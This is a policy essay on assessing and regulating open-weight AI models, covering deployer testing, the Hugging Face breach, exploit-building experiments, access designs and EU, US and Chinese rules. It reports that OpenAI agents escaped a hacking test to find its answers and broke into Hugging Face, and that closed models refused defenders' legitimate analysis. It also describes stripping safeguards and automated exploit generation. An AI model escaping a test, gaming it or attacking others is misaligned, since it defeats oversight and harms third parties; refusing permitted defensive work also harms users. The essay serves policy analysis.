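Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its refusals. One likely reason is that such data contains many requests the model should answer and hardly any it should refuse. Casper and colleagues report that later studies found the choice of data makes a large difference.

Fine-tuning on harmless data is more likely to make a model share dangerous knowledge it already has than to add new dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, such fine-tuning did not restore knowledge that had been filtered out of the training data.

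The developer's assessment covers only the model the developer released. Anyone who adapts that model should repeat the relevant safety tests on the new version, and can run them on the original too for comparison. If the original refuses 196 of 200 harmful requests and the adapted version refuses 150, they know that their training weakened the model's refusals. They can then add examples of refusals to the training data or put a filter in front of the model. EU rules already place duties on companies that modify a model heavily enough.

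This duty is reasonable for a company that wants a safe product, because the tests are cheap and the company controls the cause of any failure. It does not work for someone who removes a model's refusals on purpose, since they want the model to fail the safety test. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had published models altered in this way, 61% of which had published only one. About 89 new altered models appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. A regulator would have trouble even finding all the people responsible.

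### What a deployer can test

A deployer knows what data a model can reach, what actions it can take and who will use it. Before connecting its model to live records, the property manager in the earlier example could have tested it by asking it to remove duplicates from a database of invented tenants. The manager could also have checked whether one tenant could obtain another's details, and whether the model needed permission to delete anything.

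One successful trial proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same request. If it makes a destructive mistake once in 1,000 requests, 100 trials have about a 90% chance of missing it. The company would need roughly 3,000 trials without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Removing the model's permission to delete would take much less effort and would also protect against mistakes nobody had thought to test.

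The company cannot usefully assess whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. It has no biologists, and even if it found that the model would help, it could only withdraw its own copy and warn other people, who would still have theirs.

There is little evidence on how many organisations run even the tests they can. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, warns that many organisations adopting open-weight models are not addressing the risks. The 3% figure for image-editing Spaces is an actual measurement, but such apps attract misuse, so it is a poor guide to what hospitals or banks do.

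Some deployers choose a model because it lacks safeguards. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended models without safeguards. It classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A duty to test would not make the malicious ones safer.

### Monitoring after deployment

Tests before deployment miss rare faults and unexpected uses, so deployers also need to monitor systems in use. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, studied how well they can do this. The study, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants in total.

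They sorted monitoring into six kinds, according to whether it tracks:

- how well the system works
- the reliability of the service
- how people interact with it
- security
- compliance with the law
- wider effects on society

Participants said they lacked trusted standards for all of these. Comprehensive monitoring is expensive and needs experts who are hard to hire. It may also expose private information, which is a problem for a hospital that chose an open-weight model to keep its records private. Employees may also use AI on personal devices, where their employer cannot monitor it.

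Deployers often do not share what they learn about a model, because companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. Participants were also unsure where to report problems with a model's behaviour. If one deployer finds a fault in a widely used open-weight model, others may therefore keep using the faulty version for months. A shared reporting channel would help, though each deployer would still have to install any fix.

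In a report that collects expert opinion, Rao and colleagues list as open questions who should monitor open-weight models and who should fix the problems found. One participant called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The report does not measure how often monitoring fails. Even so, a law that simply told "downstream actors" to monitor would leave much unsettled.

### Users and the law

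Ordinary users can check an answer before acting on it and report a model that behaves badly. It would be unreasonable to expect much more, because they rarely know what is inside a product, and workshop participants told NIST that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback.

Requiring users to assess risks does not stop those who intend harm, because the danger is the reason they want the model. The law punishes such people for what they do, and the threat of prison deters some of them. But punishment depends on finding them, which may be impossible, as in the earlier example of the hospital attack.

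Civil liability works better against companies because victims can find and sue them. Drawing on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, Gomes proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms. Although courts act only after harm occurs, such liability can lead a company to test beforehand.

### Accidents and deliberate attacks

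Duties on later actors work best against accidents and product failures. The deployer can usually be identified and located and has something to lose, and it controls many of the causes. The first failure is often small enough that the deployer can correct the problem before a worse one occurs. Even after a serious failure such as a deleted database, a company can restore the data from a separate backup and change the permissions.

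They also offer some protection against ordinary misuse, such as scams or sexual images made without consent. Hosts that run models can filter requests and ban accounts, and many casual offenders will not bother to run a private copy. The protection is probably greatest for the largest models, which few people can run themselves.

Deliberate catastrophic misuse is different because the attacker can avoid almost everyone who might check. Someone planning a biological attack could download a model, remove its refusals and run it in private. The only other party involved might be the site hosting the file, where the download would look ordinary. Punishment would come after many people had died, and might not deter someone who expected to die too. Stricter security at laboratories could still stop the attack, but it is not a way of assessing the model. Someone therefore has to assess the model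 for this danger before the developer releases the weights.

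## Setting criteria that leave defenders, researchers and small firms their access

If a regulator or developer wrongly clears a dangerous model, attackers can keep it for good. Wrongly classing a useful model as too dangerous deprives the people who needed it, but this mistake is easier to correct because the developer can still publish the weights later. It is also harder to notice, since nobody records the attacks a company could have stopped with a model it never had. Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is close to such a record, because the company needed an open-weight model in an emergency and happened to have one.

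### The Hugging Face investigation

The intruders were the OpenAI models that had broken out of a hacking test. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the test's answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The security team had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events which credentials the intruders had touched and which activity was a decoy.

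The team first tried leading closed models through their commercial services. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. CBS News names Claude Opus and Claude Fable among the models that refused. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A later technical account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code.

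By running the model on its own machines, the company also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, in-house. Using a closed model would have meant sending them outside the company, even if that model had answered its requests.

People drew different lessons from this. David Sacks said the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said such models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". But in its disclosure, the company said the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident.

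The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a private model. It is weaker evidence for publishing models with the strongest hacking skills, because the team used GLM-5.2 to read logs and decode files, not to break into anything. A limit on hacking skill would have hurt Hugging Face only if it were low enough to exclude GLM-5.2.

That could easily have happened, since GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the software company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work close to the frontier. Meanwhile, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's refusals.

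A better closed service could have solved part of the problem. OpenAI runs a programme for approved defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, but admitted Hugging Face only after the attack. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, doubts that such arrangements are enough in an emergency. He writes for the security training organisation SANS that defenders need a tested model as their fallback, rather than an exception process.

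### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Microsoft and the other signers of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the most hopeful version of this argument. Until recently, an attacker could profit from spending months on a single flaw that automatic tools would miss. If a model can find the same flaws cheaply, defenders can find them too, leaving fewer for attackers to exploit.

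Mozilla tried this with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws in a single release of Firefox. That number somewhat overstates the gain, since Buntz (2026), in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity*, reports that only three warranted their own entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. But other organisations were also finding serious flaws. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 high-severity or critical flaws reported by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

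Mozilla got Mythos Preview through Anthropic's vetted programme, so its success shows that AI can help defenders but not that everyone should be able to download the model. There may also be more flaws to find than Mozilla hoped. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model trained for security work, later found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox that earlier models had missed. If each stronger model finds more flaws, it matters a great deal who gets that model first.

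Defenders also have to act on what they find. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web, Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital can't adapt that fast. Each is probably right about some defenders. A Firefox fix can reach most users within days, but a hospital may keep an outdated computer running because an expensive scanner depends on it.

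### A few months to prepare

The best closed models have so far reached each level of hacking skill before any open-weight model did. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models.

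The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One of these networks requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gives the network result less weight because the test used only a few networks and nobody was defending them.

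The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. It cautions that outside companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too wide.

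Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking in October 2026, longer than the four-month lag Epoch had found for open-weight models in general. Epoch used its own scale, so the result does not show that the gap had widened since July. Planning for a lag of a few months seems reasonable, but AISI warns that its figures cannot predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps closed models made in April.

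Open models are also cheaper to run once they match closed models' capabilities. A long attempt on one of AISI's networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make almost twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

In those months, a software maker can use a closed model to search its own code and fix the flaws it finds. A company that only runs the software can speed up its updates, isolate its most important systems and choose an open-weight model for its own investigations. Lee also recommends planting decoy accounts and machines, because automated attackers have trouble telling them from real ones. Defenders without access to the best closed models can still do most of this, but they have to wait for someone else to find the flaws.

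### When a fix shows attackers the flaw

Repairing a flaw can help attackers for a while. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a security fix before Mozilla sends the update to users. Someone who works out which flaw the fix repairs can attack people still using the old version.

*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3. Epoch AI gave the model the version number of a Firefox release and the public code changes made since then. The model used these to build working attacks that could read a file on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. It succeeded against all six releases from 17 September to 26 October 2026, and needed 12 to 48 hours and roughly $1,000 for each.

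Each attack also relied on a flaw that was not yet public, which the model found again every time. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch had spent about $100,000, though a stronger model might succeed.

Closed models could already do something similar. A few months earlier, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Epoch's result is more worrying because anyone can download GLM-5.3, and it worked without expert guidance.

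Criminals have started to use the method too. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a system that Google found on an exposed server in November 2026. The system compared versions of popular website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them without a person approving each one. It used several language models, some running on the operator's own computers. Withholding the weights of strong models would make such systems harder to build, but this operator seems to have had other models available.

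These findings weaken the letter's claim, at least for the period between a fix and its installation. They also suggest that software makers can reduce the risk without controlling models, by delivering fixes sooner after writing them and by not publishing together fixes that an attacker could combine.

### Why biology may favour the attacker

Amodei's main example against the letter is biology, where he fears an attack could come quickly while a defence would take years. In the July statement that Anthropic published, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines. Even after a vaccine is designed, somebody has to run trials, build up production and deliver the doses.

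The letter does not answer this, because its argument about defence covers only cybersecurity and it never mentions biology. The good results from software do not carry over to biology either, because Mozilla can repair a browser over the internet but nobody can make people immune to a disease that way. A lead of a few months over open-weight models would also help defenders much less if the defence took years. AISI tested only hacking, so its study does not show whether the lag in biology is similar.

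Restricting access to biological models also hinders useful work, since vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge as an attacker. But there are fairly few of these researchers, and most work at institutions that can be vetted. In cybersecurity, almost every organisation with a computer network has to defend it. Vetting therefore excludes far fewer legitimate users in virology than in cybersecurity.

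Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Tests can show how much a model helps someone find a software flaw or modify a virus, but whether defenders will respond in time depends on software makers, hospitals and vaccine factories. Whoever sets the criteria has to judge the defenders' response separately for each danger. After a few months, a model might be safe enough to publish as far as hacking is concerned but still provide too much help with modifying viruses.

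### Published weights that few people can run

A small firm may be unable to use a model even when its weights are published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes part of a system available, from access, which is whether people can use it. It divides access into resourcing (whether someone can afford the machines), technical usability (whether they have the skills and interfaces) and utility (whether the result serves their purpose).

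Running a large open-weight model in early 2025 required hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of specialised chips, by one estimate. A compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, needed at least $200,000 of chips, and the original-precision version needed about $300,000 with the longest inputs. DeepSeek v3 needed at least $256,000. These figures exclude servers, electricity and staff. DeepSeek's own service charged $1.10 per million tokens of output, so $256,000 would have bought more than 230 billion tokens. Using the service would have made more sense for most small firms.

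For such a firm, the main benefit of published weights is that several hosts can compete to run the model. A smaller model can be more useful to someone who needs to work offline, such as the DeepSeek version with 8 billion parameters that Solaiman and colleagues mention, which runs on a personal computer. A rule that withholds only the largest models may therefore harm small firms less than it appears to, provided they can still get good small ones.

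Better access also helps attackers. Solaiman and colleagues note that an easy interface lets people with few technical skills do harm, whether the model is open or closed. High running costs can discourage these people, but a state agency can afford those costs more easily than a university can.

### Who each design serves

Five designs try to keep a dangerous model from attackers without taking it from everyone else.

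| Design | Who it serves | Who it shuts out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption below a capability limit | Anyone, including people who work offline or in private | People who need a stronger model | Whoever sets the limit and measures the model |
| Vetted download | Approved organisations that must keep their data in-house | Everyone else, including those who apply too late | Usually the developer, possibly a public body |
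| Hosted fine-tuning | Firms that want a specialised model but lack the hardware | Those who need offline operation or cannot share their data | The company running the service |
| Researcher access | People with recognised credentials who study the model | Most companies, and researchers without an institution | The developer or a committee |
| Delayed publication | Everyone, once the wait is over | Those outside the early group, during the wait | Usually the developer |

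**Exemptions** are the simplest option for small firms because nobody has to apply. Amodei and Hassabis both favour them, but the limit is hard to set. A limit on hacking skill between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would have left Hugging Face with the model it used and held back the one that Epoch used against Firefox. That is easy to see now, but in June 2026 a cautious regulator might well have put the limit below GLM-5.2, since no open-weight model was then better at hacking. Before choosing a limit, a regulator could ask defenders which models they rely on and what they would use instead.

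**Vetted download** would suit an organisation like Hugging Face best, if it had applied before the attack. Existing programmes are more restrictive because they give approved users access to a hosted model but not to its weights. OpenAI, for example, first offered GPT-6 Cyber only through a programme called Daybreak Red, whose customers it chooses itself.

This kind of selection tends to favour large, well-known organisations. ARY News' *Anthropic Mythos model identifies massive Firefox security flaws before public release* (2026) reports that Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian wanted the programmers who maintain open-source software to get immediate access to models like Mythos. Many of them are unpaid volunteers, yet billions of people depend on their work. A volunteer with no employer or security department could easily fail an ordinary background check, so a programme might do better to ask what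 software the applicant maintains.

Vetting can also fail to keep people out. Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had reached Mythos Preview through an outside supplier, partly by guessing where the model was online. Anthropic was investigating the report, which nobody had confirmed at that point. A company that hosts its model can close such a route, but it could not undo a leak of downloaded weights.

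**Hosted fine-tuning** suits a small firm whose data are not very sensitive. The provider can still block misuse, but the customer gives up some independence. Solaiman and colleagues note that the provider may change the model without notice and that private data may leak. Hugging Face could hardly have uploaded a log full of stolen credentials to such a service, and a clinic with an unreliable internet connection could not depend on one.

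**Researcher access** reaches the fewest people, but it protects work that benefits everyone who later uses the model. AISI says some of its safety research requires model weights. Researcher access doesn't help a firm that wants to build a product. Its value also depends on how the committee treats people without a university post, who have found many weaknesses in published models.

**Delayed publication** is the only restriction of these that eventually gives everyone the weights, including people who work offline. It helps with flaws that already exist. In Epoch's experiment, however, GLM-5.3 exploited fixes that Mozilla wrote after the weights were public, and no delay before publication could have addressed those.

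In most of these designs, the developer decides who gets access, and the developer may compete with the applicant. A security start-up could have to ask OpenAI for the model it needs to build a rival to an OpenAI product. Published conditions for approval, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal to someone outside the company would help. Applicants should also be able to qualify in advance, because a company under attack cannot wait a week for an answer.

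### A trade with the leading developers

The designs above limit access, but none requires a developer to publish anything. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the conservative Manhattan Institute, would give American developers a reason to publish.

Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. They want to work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models, without risking prosecution. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose that any company using this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

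The schedule matters because American companies currently publish weights when it suits them, so a firm choosing a model to build on cannot plan around the next release. Gupta and colleagues think this is a main reason developers choose Chinese models. They also expect regular American releases to lower prices, since any hosting company could offer the models. Small firms, including those that never run a model themselves, would gain the most.

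The proposal is unusual in treating both mistakes as serious. The evaluation guards against publishing a dangerous model, and the schedule prevents a company from keeping a harmless one closed indefinitely. It is also a good political bargain, because companies that want legal protection have to give the public something in return.

Much would depend on what counts as a "capable" model and who runs the evaluation. A company reluctant to help its competitors could offer the weakest model that satisfied the rules. If failing the evaluation excused it from publishing, it might also have little reason to fix the model. Evaluators could face pressure to pass a model because customers were waiting for the promised release. A rule could reduce both problems by requiring the company to offer a safer substitute when a model fails, and by allowing evaluators to finish after the promised release date.

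The trade would not bind foreign developers or any company that did without the antitrust protection. It would have given Hugging Face's investigators another model to choose from, but Z.ai would still decide when to publish the next GLM.

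## What governments require now and whether one country's rules can hold

Z.ai will make that choice under Chinese law, and under European law too if it offers the model in the EU. The EU has the most demanding binding rules on dangerous models. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, although three American states have passed safety laws for the most advanced models. China's binding rules mostly concern the content that public AI services produce.

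### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the duty to assess on the provider, usually the company that developed the model and first offers it in the EU. The duty applies wherever the company is based, and posting weights for download counts as offering the model. The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine providers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

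Providers of general-purpose models have four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, including how they tested the model, and give information to companies that build on it. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the first two duties. It must still have the copyright policy and publish the data summary, but neither would show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

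The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate smaller models on other grounds, such as how many people use them. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also protect the model from theft, though for an open-weight model this matters only until the weights are public.

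A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The provider may learn this before training ends, so the Commission could ask about the training data while the provider can still change it.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, covers when to assess a model. Özcan and colleagues note that it acknowledges that published weights are hard to monitor, and so emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Companies that sign the safety chapter also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Act itself leaves the provider in charge of the assessment.

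Some open-weight models below the threshold still do not qualify for the exemption because of their licences. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a licence is not free and open source if it requires some commercial users to get a separate agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro includes this condition, so the company probably has to meet all four basic duties whatever the model's size.

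The guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If that person cannot find out the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Very few people who remove a model's safeguards would reach that level. The 17-hour attack in *Deep Ignorance* used two high-end chips. Even if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the attack would total about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/27,000 of the threshold. A larger model would take more computation to retrain, but still far less than a third of what its original training used. Because the rule measures the size of a change and not its effect, it sensibly exempts a small firm that adapts a model for customer service, but it also exempts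 someone who turns the same model into a hacking tool.

### The American review that leaves out open weights

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify by setting a threshold on a classified benchmark, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

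On 4 August, officials told the leading companies that the review would not include open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption covers Chinese models, while Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) describes it as covering models made by US companies. The rules are unpublished.

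The government has not fully explained in public why open-weight models are exempt from the voluntary review that closed models go through. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it. He also argued that regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours, but that argument applies equally to closed models, so it does not explain the exemption. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposed restrictions on Chinese models. He thinks the campaign succeeded too well, since opposing a ban does not require opposing tests.

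The exemption also creates an odd incentive. A company with a model above the classified threshold can avoid the review by planning to publish the weights, a decision that is harder to reverse than keeping them private. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking for a law to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reports that they warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems while Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable.

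A second voluntary arrangement followed on 29 September, when the White House signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks on frontier models: controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

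The accord could cover an open-weight model from Meta or Nvidia if the model were advanced enough. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company can break it without legal consequences. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Thinking Machines.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has three serious proposals for binding rules, none of which had become law by early December. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

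The most detailed public account concerns the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July and has since revised. In the July version, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

| Developer | How it qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
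| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time of deployment; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit of compliance |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its risk controls continuously |

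A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or deployment. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. As under Anthropic's draft bill, an order could contain an open-weight model only if it came before the weights were published.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons that is "not otherwise publicly available", and it excludes publicly accessible information. If help from a downloadable model counts as public, each release could make the next one easier to justify. California's law avoids this by excluding only information available in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model, which in effect keeps the baseline at what people could learn without AI.

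Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the act would create a licensing system in which advanced models need approval before release and independent organisations do the verification. This suits open weights better than an emergency order does, because the model would be checked before anyone could download it. It would also be the hardest system for a small developer to manage if approvals were slow.

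The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test each model before the company used it internally or offered it to anyone else, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, so the Act could cover the training decisions that determine whether later safeguards last.

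The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Such a rule could give Anthropic a reason to improve Claude after an incident. But the developer of an open-weight model might face a claim over a copy it had never seen, running with permissions someone else had chosen. A court would need to decide whether the developer's training or another party's changes to the model had caused the action, and often nobody would have kept the records needed to tell.

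Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. If that gap held, people could download models as capable at hacking as today's best closed ones about a year before the testing rules applied.

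The House is also considering a bill to encourage the use of American open models. *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a press release from the sponsor's office, describes how the bill would direct the Commerce Department to support their use, partly by identifying obstacles to it. Promoting open models is compatible with assessing their risks if the government tests the models before promoting them.

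### Which open-weight developers the thresholds would miss

A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens in the training data

Many large open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which lowers the total. The table applies the rule to three models whose developers published the necessary figures.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (FRONTIER)? |
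|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models are larger. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would cross the EU threshold if it used about 56 billion parameters per token, and the FRONTIER threshold if it used about 560 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, so it could plausibly fall between the two thresholds. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of computation.

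The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the new regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would protect small companies as computing gets cheaper. But developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a growing number of dangerous models could fall below thresholds that the regulator could not lower.

Some developers would be exempt from the stronger duties even if their models used enough computation, because a company would also have to meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. Anthropic's proposal requires only one of the two. A developer that gives its weights away may spend heavily for years before it earns much, so it could meet the spending threshold but not the revenue one.

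Moonshot could be close to the "large" tier. The Straits Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that it has access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, they would cost about $350 million a year, or just over $1 billion over three years. Moonshot would have to spend roughly ten times that, and have revenue above $5 billion, before it had to hire a verifier. Z.ai and Thinking Machines are also far smaller than the companies that the tier requiring a verifier seems designed for. Google or Meta might qualify, but outside verification would still not cover several of the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

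Instead of lowering every threshold, governments could make a narrower change and require an outside check before a developer of any size publishes the weights of a model with dangerous test results. Only companies planning such a release, which can't be undone, would bear the cost, and the government could pay for small companies' checks.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish basic information about a new model by the time they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law clearly covers open-weight models, because it defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy.

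New York and Illinois have passed related laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York laws use revenue only to decide who counts as a "large" developer. So a developer that gives away a frontier model and earns nothing from it still has the basic duties. These laws mostly require developers to explain their own assessments, and California's does not require approval before release.

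Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the July FRONTIER Act would have replaced these state rules with a federal rule. Hashim and colleagues note that all three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

### China

China's main binding rule is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. A company that offers a service to the public in mainland China must carry out a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Neither the amount of training nor the publication of weights triggers an assessment, and the measures do not cover research that never reaches the Chinese public. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules apply to open and closed models alike but focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

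Moonshot and Z.ai both run public services, so the measures cover those services. But checking for prohibited content is a poor test of whether someone abroad could retrain the model to attack a hospital.

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, deals with open weights more directly. It publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the committee recommends that open-source developers work more closely with the communities that share their models. Together they would strengthen rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and clarify each party's security obligations.

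This resembles the shared responsibility that Srikumar and colleagues proposed in 2024, but it is a recommendation, not a legal duty. The framework's earlier versions were also guidance without penalties of their own. Chinese regulators can turn guidance into binding standards later, and companies may follow it before then to stay on good terms with the government. For now, the decision to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks looks like Z.ai's own.

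The table compares the current rules and proposals.

| Rule | Who must assess | When | What triggers it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider | Around release and afterwards; notice can come during training | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Binding |
| US federal review | Government agencies | Up to 30 days before release | A classified benchmark, with open weights reportedly exempt | Voluntary |
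| White House accord | The company and an outside auditor | During training and deployment | Signing the accord and working on frontier models | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, plus a verifier if it is very large | A report by deployment; continuous verification | 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | Bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | An advanced model | Bill |
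| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Before internal or external deployment | A frontier model | Discussion draft |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | By deployment | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Binding |
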